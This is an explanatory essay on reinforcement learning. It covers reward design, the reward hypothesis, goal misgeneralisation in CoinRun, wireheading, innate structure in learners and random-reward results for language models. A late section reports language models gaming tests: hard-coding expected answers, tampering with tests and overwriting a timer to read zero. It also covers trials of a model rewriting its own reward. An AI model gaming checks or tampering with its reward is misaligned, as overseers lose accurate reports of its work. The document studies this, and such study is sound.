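Real sensors can also make the table too big. The hobby robot that treats its body as a black box uses the last three positions of the line as its state and gets more reward the closer the line is to the middle. RobotShop Community's *self learning robot*, which seems to describe the same machine, lists 128 possible values for each position. This gives about 2.1 million states, compared with three in the worked example, so the maker replaced the table with a neural network that estimates its entries. The robot does all its learning on board and has no other controller to fall back on. Neither page gives a training time.

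Some robots that people describe as learning from reward have the skill built into the reward. Lese and Lyman, in *Reinforcement Learning and its Applications*, start with equal weights on 21 turning speeds. Their program finds the centre of the line in the camera picture and calculates how fast the robot should turn. If the line is three-quarters of the way across the picture, for example, the program calculates a right turn at 0.25 radians per second. It then multiplies the weight of the nearest turning speed by 5 and the weights of speeds slightly further away by 2. The robot's steering is therefore built into the "reward function", which calculates the correct action for the learner to copy. In Barto's terms, this function is a teacher rather than a critic.

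A robot can also learn from an explicit teacher. In *Machine Learning With A Lego Mindstorms Robot*, Townsend (2006) began with a robot that turned one way when its sensor reading was above a fixed threshold and the other way when it was below. She replaced the threshold with a learner and trained it on the correct turn for each reading. The robot could then learn to follow either edge of the line. Because it was given the right answers, it isn't an example of learning from a built-in reward.

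### A car on a country road

Cars can learn to stay in a lane in much the same way, usually with a reward like the small robot's. *Survey of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) found that lane-keeping studies almost always base the reward on the distance from the centre line, and *Review of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2023) reports the same.

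Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Drive in a Day*, rejected that reward because a system trained on it can only be as good as the human intuition behind the reward. They instead rewarded a two-seater electric car, with a single camera on its roof, for its forward speed. A run ended when the safety driver had to take over. Riedmiller and colleagues had earlier trained a car to follow a GPS route by rewarding it for staying close to the route. Kendall and colleagues describe theirs as the first real car driven by deep reinforcement learning, which uses a neural network with many layers in place of a table.

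Their reward includes no penalty for leaving the lane. With γ at 0, the car would only learn to go fast. They set γ at 0.9, as in the worked example, so losing all later reward counts against leaving the lane. Losing the line likewise has a value of 0 in the small robot's table because no reward follows it.

The network started with random settings. In a simulator it reliably learned to follow a lane within 10 runs, and on a real road 250 metres long it took what the paper calls "a handful" of runs. On the real car, it learned much faster when a second network compressed the camera images.

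The safety driver supplied much of the necessary knowledge about lanes by judging when the car was beyond recovery and putting it back in the lane for the next run. But the driver never showed the car how to steer, and so was part of the reward generator rather than a teacher. Kendall and colleagues are nearly right to describe their algorithm as off-the-shelf, with no adaptation to the task, but they had used a simulator of the same task to choose its learning rate, the amount of training between runs and the rule for ending a run. These settings contain no instructions for steering, but they make the car more likely to learn to steer.

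This was an early result on one short road, and a competition soon showed that such a skill can work poorly in a new setting. *The AI Driving Olympics at NeurIPS 2018* (2019) describes how a team from the software company JetBrains used the same learning algorithm as Kendall and colleagues to train a lane-follower in simulation for Duckietown, a model town for small robots. The reward was the robot's speed multiplied by the cosine of the angle between its heading and the correct one, so a robot pointing 60 degrees off course earned half the full reward for its speed, and a stationary robot earned nothing. Like most of the finalists, the team found it difficult to transfer the skill to the real robot. According to the report, hand-written controllers can do quite well in the real town after calibration, and it isn't clear whether transfer is harder for reinforcement learning than for other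 methods.

### The argument

The worked example gives an argument about what an observer can infer from a behaviour that nobody taught:

1. Robots of this design reliably come to follow lines, and nobody shows them how.
2. Their line-following comes from a learner and a reward, working through the robot's body and the track.
3. Before training, the learner held nothing specific to following lines.
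4. The reward scored the result of each move and did not specify which move to make.
5. Therefore, the reliable and untaught appearance of a behaviour does not show that it is a built-in skill.

The argument works by counterexample, so one robot that satisfies the first four premises is enough. But it doesn't show that any particular animal learned its behaviour, since a robot programmed to follow lines does so as reliably as one that learned to.

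Premise 4 rules out robots like Lese and Lyman's, whose reward contains the answer. Premise 3 is the easiest to challenge. The example robot's table held only zeros, but its sensors gave the learner ready-made states, and its engineer had chosen three actions that suit the task. A robot with a camera and no such states would have far more to learn, and might learn to follow something other than the line.

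## The reward and the goal the trained agent acquires

Engineers often call a reward the robot's goal. That description fits the line-follower on tracks like those it trained on, but it can fail elsewhere. Suppose that every training line ran at the same distance from a wall on the robot's right, and that the robot also has a sensor for its distance from the wall. When the robot drifts right, the line moves under its left sensor and the wall gets nearer. When it drifts left, the line moves under its right sensor and the wall gets further away. The robot can therefore earn full reward by steering with either the line sensors or the wall sensor.

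Which reading the agent comes to rely on depends on how it learns. Suppose it calculates each value by adding a share from the line reading to a share from the wall reading, instead of looking the value up in a table. Each share is the strength of the signal times a learned weight, and the update changes each weight in proportion to the strength of its signal. If the wall signal is twice as strong as the line signal, its weight grows twice as fast. That weight then multiplies a signal twice as strong, so the wall contributes four times as much as the line. After training, a value of 10 consists of 8 from the wall and 2 from the line.

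The engineer now switches off the learning and puts the robot on a track where the line bends left, away from the wall. The line is under the left sensor, but the wall is at its usual distance. In training, the line was always in the centre when the wall was at that distance.

| Action | Share from the line | Share from the wall | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn left | 2 | 7.2 | 9.2 |
| Go straight | 1.8 | 8 | 9.8 |
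| Turn right | 0 | 7.2 | 7.2 |

The robot goes straight and leaves the line. From then on, only the wall shares steer it, left when the wall is near and right when the wall is far, so it follows the wall competently but earns no reward. If the line signal had instead been stronger by the same factor, the totals for turning left and going straight would swap, and the robot would follow the line. The reward and the training tracks are the same in both cases.

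"The robot's goal" could mean three things. It could be a dark floor under the centre sensor, which the reward generator gives reward for. It could be a high discounted return on the training tracks, which training adjusts the policy towards and which depends on γ and the tracks as well as the reward. Or it could be keeping the wall at a fixed distance, which the finished policy does on a new track. The essay *two notions of a goal* similarly distinguishes success metrics from target states. It adds that people are born with very few target states, such as suckling, and learn the rest from feedback.

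What the designer wants can differ from all of these. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy argue in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that reward functions often mix people's ultimate ends with their beliefs about how to achieve them. For example, an engineer who wants parcels delivered might reward a robot for staying on the line because the line leads to the loading bay.

### The reward hypothesis

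Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis* is the main case for identifying goals with rewards. It holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" can be thought of as maximising the expected total of a single number the agent receives. Taha's *Unraveling the reward hypothesis* dates it to 2004.

In 2021 Sutton, David Silver and two colleagues went further in "Reward is enough", proposing that intelligence itself serves to maximise reward. A squirrel's reward might be how long it survives or how little pain it feels, and it would acquire its abilities because they help it get more of that reward. "Scalar reward is not enough", a critical reply by Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), lists perception, language, imitation and social intelligence among the abilities that Sutton and his colleagues hoped to explain this way. When an interviewer for AIhub asked Sutton whether the claim was that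 an agent trying to maximise reward in a general setting would become generally intelligent, he answered that this was "not unfair".

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly when the older hypothesis is true. They treat a goal as a set of preferences over histories, where a history is the sequence of everything an agent observes and does. A suitable reward exists if and only if the preferences meet five conditions. Four come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice:

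- The preferences rank every pair of options, though ties are allowed.
- They don't go round in circles.
- Mixing the same chance of a third outcome into two options doesn't change which is better.
- If A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

Under these four conditions a number can measure how good each history is, and the reward for a move could simply be the increase in that number. But working out the increase might require the agent's entire past. Bowling and colleagues' fifth condition makes it possible to calculate the reward from the latest step alone. It says that putting the same step in front of two histories must shrink the difference between them by a factor that depends only on that step. If the factor is 0.9, two histories that differ in value by 1 differ by 0.9 once the step comes first, whatever else they contain. The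 value u of a history is then

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

where t is the first step, h is the rest of the history and r(t) is the reward for the step. This is the familiar discounted return, except that γ can vary from step to step.

The theorem covers a designer's preferences as well as an agent's own, but it concerns which rewards exist, not what a learner does with them. The line-follower's reward is higher for staying on the line than for losing it, which matches its engineer's preference, yet the robot in the example still followed the wall.

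### Goals that no single reward expresses

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, looked for goals that a reward can't convey. They imagine a designer, Alice, who can communicate a task to a learner, Bob, only through a reward that depends on the current move. For example, she can't convey the task "always move in the same direction" on a grid, where any direction will do.

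To see why in a smaller case, suppose a delivery robot works in two corridors, and Alice doesn't mind whether it keeps left or right as long as it does the same in both. The two consistent policies should then earn the most reward. But if they do, keeping left and keeping right must earn the same reward in each corridor, so a robot that keeps left in one and right in the other earns just as much.

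Alice could get around this by rewarding only keeping left, but that rules out an alternative she would have accepted. Or she could expand the robot's state to include the side it last used, so that the reward can depend on it. Bowling and colleagues show that the original preferences break their fifth condition, and mention a follow-up by Abel and others that resolves such cases by adding to the state.

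Such tasks are not rare. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies, 200 at a time, for small environments, mostly with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no suitable reward, and the proportion grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists. Finally, they show that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments even if no single reward works in all of them. This result matters more than the others for built-in rewards, which have to work wherever the creature ends up.

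Vamplew and colleagues object to representing reward as a single number. Animals have to deal with many needs, such as hunger, thirst and pain, which work on different timescales. Pain needs an immediate response, while hunger can wait for hours or days. "Reward is enough" had allowed for several objectives by adding them up with weights, but weighted sums can't select every sensible compromise. Suppose a self-driving taxi can score 10 for speed and 0 for safety, 0 for speed and 10 for safety, or 4 for each. If the weights add up to 1, the compromise always scores 4 and at least one of the extremes scores 5 or more.

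Curt Welch defended the single number in an earlier newsgroup exchange, *Ben G on reinforcement-learning and the wirehead problem* (Tyler, 2009). He argued that a creature has only one right arm and must either raise it or lower it, so it needs some formula for comparing its rewards. Tyler replied that animals don't combine all their signals centrally, because some signals produce action through spinal reflexes. Those reflexes are built-in skills, though, and are weak evidence about how a learner should choose. Welch is right that something has to settle each choice, but it needn't be a weighted sum. If the taxi multiplied its two scores, the compromise would get 16 and the extremes 0.

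Several reward numbers can also express more goals than a single number can. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that they can pick out any set of deterministic policies, which would include Alice's two. Bowling and colleagues point out that this requires breaking at least one of the five conditions, which is a defect only for those who think every goal should meet them. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that anyone who accepts the reward hypothesis has to reject goals whose parts can't be compared or measured on one scale.

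None of these limits affects the line-follower, because a single number is enough to convey its task. It fails on the new track for a different reason, and researchers have reproduced the same kind of failure in much larger learners.

### The CoinRun experiment

CoinRun is a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and runs and jumps to reach a coin, avoiding enemies and obstacles. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a neural network to play it from the pixels on the screen. The network received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. A program generates the levels, so their layouts differ, but in training the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

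For the test, Langosco and colleagues put the coin in random places that the character could reach. The agent still handled the obstacles well, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. This is *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent keeps its skills in new conditions but appears to pursue something other than what it was rewarded for in training. An agent that fell into the first pit would also have received no reward, but that would have been a failure of skill.

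An agent running to the right will often hit the coin by accident, so its results need to be compared with a baseline. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, only slightly more often than a baseline agent, which got it in 55.50%. The replication suggests that the trained agent may have done slightly better because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

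More varied training largely solved the problem. Langosco and colleagues found that the agent did much better when just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. In another replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), placing the training coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. A few training lines in the middle of the room should likewise help the wall-following robot. But in a maze where the reward was cheese in the top right corner, Langosco and colleagues had to scatter the cheese over quite a large area before the agent stopped using the corner as a guide.

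They also trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 cases. "Reach the yellow thing" fits the training rewards exactly as well as "reach the line", so the agent misgeneralised only relative to the goal its designers intended.

In a third game, the agent earned reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Keys were scarce in training. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the spare keys were useless. It had come to pursue keys for their own sake, much as an animal does with a secondary reinforcer.

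Even "run to the right" may be too simple a description of what the CoinRun agent learned. Langosco and colleagues report that in further tests it described the agent's movements better than "run to the wall" did. But the part of the network that estimated future reward had learned to rely on location instead. The part that chose movements and the part that estimated reward had learned different substitutes for the coin, so there may be no single fact about which goal the agent had.

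### Whether trained agents pursue reward itself

If the CoinRun agent wasn't after coins, it wasn't after reward either, since it ran past both. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that we should expect this, and he restates the argument in a later post, *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*. He says that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and that none of the computations it strengthens need be about reward. He suggested replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater", which doesn't imply that the system must want it. Similarly, people come to value their friends and interests long before they hear that the brain has a reward system.

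The argument depends on the type of learner. Turner was writing about policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly. An agent that plans by searching for the actions with the highest predicted reward does aim at reward, because its designer wrote that aim into the search. Q-learning is in between, because the robot picks the action with the highest estimated return but can estimate that return well only for actions it has tried.

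Turner has also withdrawn part of his original case, the argument that a system can't start out seeking reward because it has no concept of reward yet. Language models are trained on text about reward before any reinforcement learning begins, so they may already have thoughts about reward that reinforcement learning could strengthen. He still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't make a model seek the reward signal for its own sake.

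### When an agent can reach its own reward generator

A reward generator is physical, and an agent may find a way to influence it. Suppose the line-follower can lower a black flap over its centre sensor. Every move then earns 1 wherever the robot goes, so having the flap down is worth 10, compared with about 8.3 for following the line on a track with bends.

Suppose the robot, still learning from a table, lowers the flap by chance. The entry for doing so rises to 0.5 at first. If the robot then drives around for long enough with the flap down, the value it assigns to that situation climbs to nearly 10. The engineer raises the flap again, and three more chance tries take the entry to 5.25, 7.6 and 8.8. From then on the robot lowers the flap whenever it can. But if it never tries the flap while learning, the entry stays at 0 and the robot goes on following lines.

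Researchers call this kind of self-stimulation *wireheading*. In the 2009 exchange, Welch accepted that a machine's apparent goals would be secondary reinforcers, and that it wouldn't know it could control its reward until it had experienced doing so, but he thought it would then be addicted. He wrote that wireheading is what such systems "are built to do". He suggested fitting pain sensors to the parts the machine should leave alone, but he didn't think this would stop a machine that understood its own design, because it could build another machine to make the modification, then strap itself down so that it couldn't back out.

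Tyler saw no logical reason for a machine to conclude that its goal was its own reward signal. A machine whose reward had always come from collecting gold might take gold to be its goal, and would then see wireheading as a terrible way to get gold. He pointed to people who refuse addictive drugs. Welch answered that no one has yet had the means to wirehead properly, and that drugs are a poor substitute because they wear off.

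Welch's argument conflates what training adjusts a machine towards with what the machine will pursue once it finds this out. The wall-following robot shows that these can differ, since knowing why it was built wouldn't by itself change how it steers. As a remedy, Tyler proposed giving the machine a belief, with a probability of 1, that its purpose was to collect gold. But this belief would be built in, so the machine would no longer be an example of a generic learner that acquired its aims from reward.

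The evidence from language models up to 2025 favours Turner on the narrow question of whether models seek the signal itself. The AI company Anthropic tried to lead a model by stages towards rewriting its own reward function, and by Turner's count the model did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials. In his later post, Turner distinguishes seeking the signal from *specification gaming*, where a model finds an unintended way to satisfy the test it was set, such as writing the expected answers directly into its code. Models did this often, and he says that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet cut corners more than any other model he had used.

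Motives are harder to establish than behaviour. Turner acknowledges that different motives can lead to the same action, and that a model that writes about getting "higher reward" may just mean doing well. One commenter under the post thinks the evidence points to something in between. In this commenter's view, OpenAI's o3 model seems to want to "solve the task", and will tamper with the tests if that counts as solving it, but probably wouldn't short-circuit its reward if it could. Another commenter finds it plausible that models will care about literal reward, because many people would wirehead if they had a reliable way to do it.

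The boundary between gaming a test and taking control of the reward signal is also unclear. One commenter describes a model that was told to make a program run faster and overwrote the timer so that it always read zero. Another replies that the timer is only an input to the reward function, like a camera. The line-follower's flap similarly changes what the sensor detects but not the rule for calculating the reward.

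### The 2025 dispute over reward design

Silver and Sutton argued in 2025 that AI systems should learn mainly from their own experience instead of from human data, with rewards based on measurable effects in the world. A fitness assistant's reward, for instance, could depend on its user's heart rate and sleep. Steven Byrnes agrees that the field may return to such agents, but he complains in his essay on reward function design that hardly anyone is working out what the rewards should be. A 300-page textbook, he says, will typically spend a few paragraphs on that question and the rest on how to maximise the chosen reward. He finds the same imbalance in neuroscience, where researchers study how the brain learns from reward far more than they study what it finds rewarding.

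Byrnes considers the existing proposals for a safe reward "fundamentally doomed". One difficulty is that a reward function can only respond to what it detects, so a penalty for bad behaviour is in effect a penalty for getting caught. He wants researchers to study how the human reward function sometimes produces compassion and respect for social norms.

A reader of the essay doubted that any single reward, however clever, could be enough, because a powerful learner that optimises one number tends to push it to extremes. The reader would put reward alongside other things a designer can choose, such as the learner's earlier training and its environment. CoinRun gives some support to this view. The agent was rewarded only for getting the coin, which was exactly what the designers wanted, and they improved its behaviour by moving the coins.

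## How much is built into a learner called generic

The line-follower is an example of apparent innateness only if nothing specific to following lines was built into its learner before training. But its engineer had made the task easier by choosing its sensors, actions, exploration method and discount factor.

### What the line-follower was given

The sensors helped most, because they reduce everything in front of the robot to the position of the line. Suppose the engineer replaced them with a strip of 20 pixels, each reading dark or light, and gave the learner the raw pattern as its state. If the line is two pixels wide, a clean floor produces 19 patterns. One speck of dirt makes another 324 possible, and a second speck adds 2,465 more. The table has a separate row for each pattern, so what the robot has learned about a line on the left doesn't help when a speck appears on the right. A camera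 with 8 by 8 pixels has 2⁶⁴ possible patterns. At ten moves a second, trying each of three actions once in every pattern would take about 175 billion years, although the robot would never meet most of them.

The three actions also suit the task, since each turn moves the line by exactly one sensor. If each turn moved it only a tenth as far, a robot that started with the line under its left sensor and chose at random would need 150 commands on average to centre the line or lose it, instead of 1.5, because most of the turns would cancel out. A typical successful attempt would include about 55 left turns and 45 right turns, so the reward at the end would be weak evidence of which kind had helped. Real motors make learning harder still because they allow many more commands. With 21 speeds for each of two wheels there are 441, and if the speeds vary continuously, the table would need infinitely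 many columns.

Even the choice of discount factor, γ, depends on how long a move lasts. If the robot picks ten commands in the time it used to pick one, a γ of 0.9 per command compounds to 0.35 over the same time. The engineer would have to raise γ to about 0.99 to give later rewards the same weight as before. The robot also needed to make random moves at a sensible rate, and it needed someone to put it back on the track.

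None of this makes the robot follow the line. When the engineer reversed the sign of the reward, a robot with the same sensors and actions learned to keep the line away from its centre sensor. The engineer built in useful content about lines, but the robot could use it to avoid them as well as to follow them. The premise is therefore true of the steering, even though the robot was not a blank slate.

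A system can also learn from raw pixels. Marcus describes one that the AI company DeepMind built in 2015 to play Atari video games. It started with the pixels, the score and the possible joystick moves, and wasn't given the rules of any game. But its learner was a neural network that could recognise a pattern anywhere on the screen, so it didn't have to learn about every screen separately.

### Why every learner needs a bias

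In 1980 the computer scientist Tom Mitchell defined *bias* as any basis for preferring one generalisation to another besides its fit with the observed examples. He argued that a learner with no bias can't generalise beyond those examples. Suppose a robot has three on-off sensors, which give eight possible patterns, and it has been shown the correct turn, left or right, for five of them. Eight rules fit those five examples, because each of the three remaining patterns could call for either turn. For any one of the remaining patterns, four of the rules require a left turn and four a right turn, so the examples alone give no reason to choose either.

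David Wolpert's *no-free-lunch theorem* of 1996 generalises this result. Every learner has the same expected error when it is scored only on cases outside its training data and the scores are averaged over all possible rules with equal weight. In the example, a learner that always turns left on a new pattern gets 1.5 of the three right on average, and so does one that copies the answer for the most similar pattern it knows. Wolpert and William Macready proved a related theorem for search in 1997. Any two search methods that never test the same point twice perform equally well when their results are averaged over all possible scoring functions.

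The equal weighting fails in practice. Similar views of a track usually require similar turns, so the learner that copies the most similar case will do better on real tracks. Marcus uses Wolpert's theorem to argue that no system can do without innate algorithms, and he quotes the computer scientist Pedro Domingos on the assumptions built into different methods. Neural networks, for example, rely on continuity, meaning that a small change in the input usually makes only a small change in the right answer. That assumption helps with lines, walls, balls and faces, so a learner can have a strong bias and still be generic relative to any one of them.

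The line-follower's table is close to Mitchell's unbiased learner, because what it learns about one reading doesn't help it act on a reading it has never received. This works only because the sensors generalise, giving the same reading for many different views of the floor.

### The flatworm and the piano

Daryl McCullough made a blunter version of the argument in Venzke's newsgroup thread in January 2010. He told Curt Welch that reinforcement won't get a learner very far from an inadequate starting point. No reinforcements, however cleverly designed, could teach a flatworm to play the piano, and conditioning has no effect on a rock. He thought humans are born with a way of learning good enough for language, science and mathematics, and that AI researchers didn't know how to build one.

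Welch answered, "Right, that's obvious." Psychologists see conditioning as something they do to an animal, he wrote, but an AI engineer has to build a machine that responds to it. He also conceded that reinforcement learning works well only when special sensors pick out the features that matter and there are few possible actions. With too many features or actions, it is unworkable on its own. He described one researcher's robot with at least four modules, only one of which did the reinforcement learning. The others were mostly "adapters" that turned a hard problem into one the learner could handle.

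Welch's own experiments had run into the same problem. He had built networks that sorted pulses from sensors into categories. Reward could train them to some extent, but the categories they formed weren't useful. He explained that a network with no internal signal for dogs can't learn to switch on a light when it sees one. He still expected the solution to be simple, and had bet a friend that someone would find it by 2015.

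McCullough is right about the flatworm, but its limits don't come from a lack of inborn knowledge about pianos. A child is born with far more than a flatworm, but presumably with nothing about pianos, which have existed for only about three centuries. The child's learner is therefore generic relative to piano-playing, although it is far from empty. The starting point McCullough suggested, the assumption that events close together in space and time are more likely to be causally related, isn't specific to music either.

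The objection is stronger for behaviours old enough for natural selection to have prepared an animal for them, because a rich starting point could then include part of the behaviour itself.

### What DeepMind built into AlphaZero

In 2017 DeepMind announced that its program AlphaGo Zero had reached superhuman strength at the board game Go "starting *tabula rasa*", with no knowledge of the game beyond its basic rules. Marcus disputes that description by listing what the programmers had built into it.

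The program had the rules and the structure of the board from the start. It also had Monte Carlo tree search, a procedure for trying out sequences of moves and countermoves and keeping statistics on the results. Its network had convolutional layers, which let it recognise the same pattern of stones in different parts of the board. It also had a sampling method that used the fact that rotating or reflecting a Go board makes no difference to the game. The later AlphaZero, which also played chess and the Japanese game shogi, didn't use this method for chess, where a rotated board is not equivalent. Marcus presumes that people made that choice from their knowledge of the games.

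Marcus treats an agent's abilities as the product of innate algorithms, innate ways of representing information, innate knowledge and experience. A true blank slate would have no innate knowledge or representations and only a minimal algorithm, such as a rule for adjusting connections after a reward. The line-follower has almost no innate knowledge, since its table starts with zeros, but its three sensor readings are a built-in representation. DeepMind's Atari system had less built in than AlphaGo Zero, since it had no built-in rules or tree search and did not use symmetries.

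Marcus infers that AlphaGo Zero owed part of its strength to its extra structure. This is plausible, but the comparison needed to show it is missing. He suspects that DeepMind tried the Atari system on Go and did not report that it failed, but he offers no evidence. He also admits that nobody had searched systematically for the kinds of innate knowledge that help across many tasks. DeepMind's MuZero, published in 2020, later shortened his list. It kept the tree search but learned its own model of how moves play out, where AlphaZero had used the rules, and it matched AlphaZero at all three games.

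Little on the list favours winning. If the reward were reversed, as in Byrnes's example, the same rules and search would help the program learn to lose. Marcus himself says the system might need retraining from scratch to play for a loss, which implies that its training supplied the strategy. AlphaZero's learner was therefore specialised for board games but generic with respect to playing them well.

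Researchers also disagree more broadly about how much an intelligent machine needs built in from the start. In a 2017 debate, Marcus proposed ten candidates, including representations of objects, causality and a capacity for cost-benefit analysis. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, thought none of them had to be innate. Marcus points out that LeCun's most famous work was on convolution, which gives a network the built-in assumption that an object is the same object wherever it appears.

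### Wiring from the genome

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in 2019 that animals depend less on learning than AI researchers tend to assume. Many animals are competent soon after birth, before they have had much time to learn, so he concluded that the genome specifies much of the wiring behind their behaviour.

However, the genome is too small to list the brain's connections one by one. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, which can hold 6 billion bits. A human brain has about 100 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections. Naming the neuron at the far end of a connection takes about 37 bits, so a full list would need about 600,000 times the genome's capacity. The genes must instead encode compact rules for wiring the brain. Zador calls this limit the *genomic bottleneck*.

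In 2024, Sergey Shuvaev, Zador and colleagues tested how much skill could pass through such a bottleneck in artificial networks. They trained a network on a task, then trained a much smaller one to predict the strength of each connection from labels for the two neurons it joins. For example, a layer that connects 1,000 neurons to another 1,000 has a million connections. Ten binary digits can label each neuron, so the small network needs 20 inputs. With 30 units between its inputs and its output, it has only 630 connections.

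The team then used the predictions to build a fresh network and tested it before any further training. Several standard types of network could be compressed by several orders of magnitude, and the fresh networks could perform almost as well as fully trained ones. A small genome therefore doesn't prove that an animal's skills are learned. But the experiment doesn't show that natural selection has compressed any particular skill in this way.

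Byrnes, who thinks the cortex learns from scratch, instead takes the same shortage of space as a sign that some of the brain's fine wiring is random. He can accept Zador's point about newborn animals because his Steering Subsystem includes built-in skills, so he and Zador need only disagree about how much the cortex contributes to those skills. Marcus cites a study from 2000 in which the brain's basic structure formed even without normal signal transmission between neurons. The study doesn't settle the matter, since Byrnes already allows the genes to set the large-scale wiring.

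A built-in skill can also train the learner. In *Learning from Innate Behaviors*, Sharkey wrote fixed rules for avoiding obstacles and finding goals, which he called "innate", and used them to drive a mobile robot while a neural network learned to copy their commands. The trained networks finished their tasks faster and more smoothly than the rules did, and kept further from the walls. The best network had learned from other trained networks and contained none of the original rules, although its skill began with them.

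### Random rewards that improved mathematics

The visitor who watched the two line-followers mistook a learned skill for a built-in one. Researchers who train language models can make the reverse mistake and credit the reward with a skill the learner already had. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of it. Many models then go through *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, in which a program rewards the model for each problem it answers correctly. The model has already learned a great deal before this second stage begins.

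In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tried the second stage with rewards assigned at random. With correct rewards, the model Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved by 29.1 percentage points on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. With random rewards it improved by 21.4 points. The first version of the paper also reported a gain of 24.1 points from rewarding incorrect answers.

Shao and colleagues used GRPO, a method that samples several answers to a problem and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. Random rewards should raise and lower each answer's probability equally often. But GRPO also has a clipping rule, which stops an update from pushing a choice further once its probability has moved by a certain proportion. If the limit is 20%, a choice with a probability of 0.9 can hit the lower limit at 0.72 but never the upper one, which would be 1.08. Clipping therefore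 limits decreases in that choice's probability but not increases, so the choice tends to become more likely. A choice with a probability of 0.1 can hit both limits, at 0.08 and 0.12. They argue that this bias strengthens habits the model already has.

One such habit in Qwen was to reason by writing computer code, without running it. The share of answers that used code rose from 65% to over 90% under spurious rewards. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* emphasises that code use also correlated with accuracy during training, which means that much of the training made the model use an existing method more often. Llama3 and OLMo2 models often gained nothing from such rewards.

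Others suspect that Qwen's training data included the test problems. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the dispute, reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of MATH-500 from the first 60% of each problem, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. The gains also largely vanished on the 2025 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the main experiment, and random rewards again helped Qwen but did little for Llama or harmed it. It adds that a mismatch in the prompt format probably made Qwen's starting score too low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu similarly question the starting scores in several reinforcement learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*. A follow-up, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, found that an irrelevant prompt improved Qwen's MATH-500 result by 19.4% over the default prompt, without any training.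 A model that improves this much from a change of prompt could already solve many of the problems.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, reject both clipping and contamination as the main explanation. They consider the clipping bias too small, and they believe their training data doesn't overlap with Qwen's. In their account, random rewards do less damage to a stronger model because it produces fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded by accident. If a model gives eight answers and a coin toss decides whether each is rewarded, a model that is right 80% of the time is rewarded for 0.8 wrong answers on average, and one that is right 20% of the time is rewarded for 3.2.

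Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, tested this by changing only the learner. They took two saved versions of the model OLMo-2, one from the end of its main pretraining and one from after about 0.1% more text from a higher-quality mixture. They then trained both on the same sets of answers with the same random rewards, 16 times for each set.

| Source of the answers | Average gain, earlier version | Average gain, later version |
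|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | 0.6 points | 4.5 points |
| Later version | 2.9 points | 13.7 points |

Both learners were rewarded for the same number of wrong answers, so that number can't explain why the later version gained more. Leaked test questions can't fully explain it either, because Mao and colleagues generated the arithmetic problems themselves. In another experiment, they replaced the questions with random text. Random rewards still raised the accuracy of a later version of the model from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% if the prompt kept its instruction to solve a maths problem. Without the instruction, accuracy never went above 23%.

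These gains are erratic. Across twelve versions from the later stage of training, the average change under random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and the gain exceeded 10 points in only three. The highest scores come from the luckiest runs, so the averages are the fairer measure. Mao and colleagues accept that the model may only have learned to produce its correct answers more reliably. Even so, a random reward carries no information about which answers are right, so any improvement must draw on what the learner and its prompts already contained.

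### Whether correct rewards add new abilities

A correct reward carries information about the task, but Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that it too mostly brings out existing abilities. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, using pass@k, a measure that counts a problem as passed if at least one of a model's k attempts is correct.

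Suppose an untrained model solves each of two problems in 2% of attempts, while a trained model always solves the first and never the second. On a single attempt, the trained model averages 50% and the untrained one 2%. With 128 attempts per problem, the untrained model has a 92% chance of solving each problem at least once, while the trained model still averages 50%.

Yue and colleagues found this kind of reversal on every benchmark. The trained models did better when given one attempt, but the original models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, an original model with 32 billion parameters was about 9% ahead at 128 attempts. On the 2024 AIME problems, the original model could also solve almost every problem the trained model could. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the original model's correct answers to the hardest problems in one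 set and found at least one valid solution for 24 of the 25 problems it had answered, so lucky guesses don't seem to explain the results. By contrast, training a model on a stronger model's worked reasoning did extend the range of problems it could solve.

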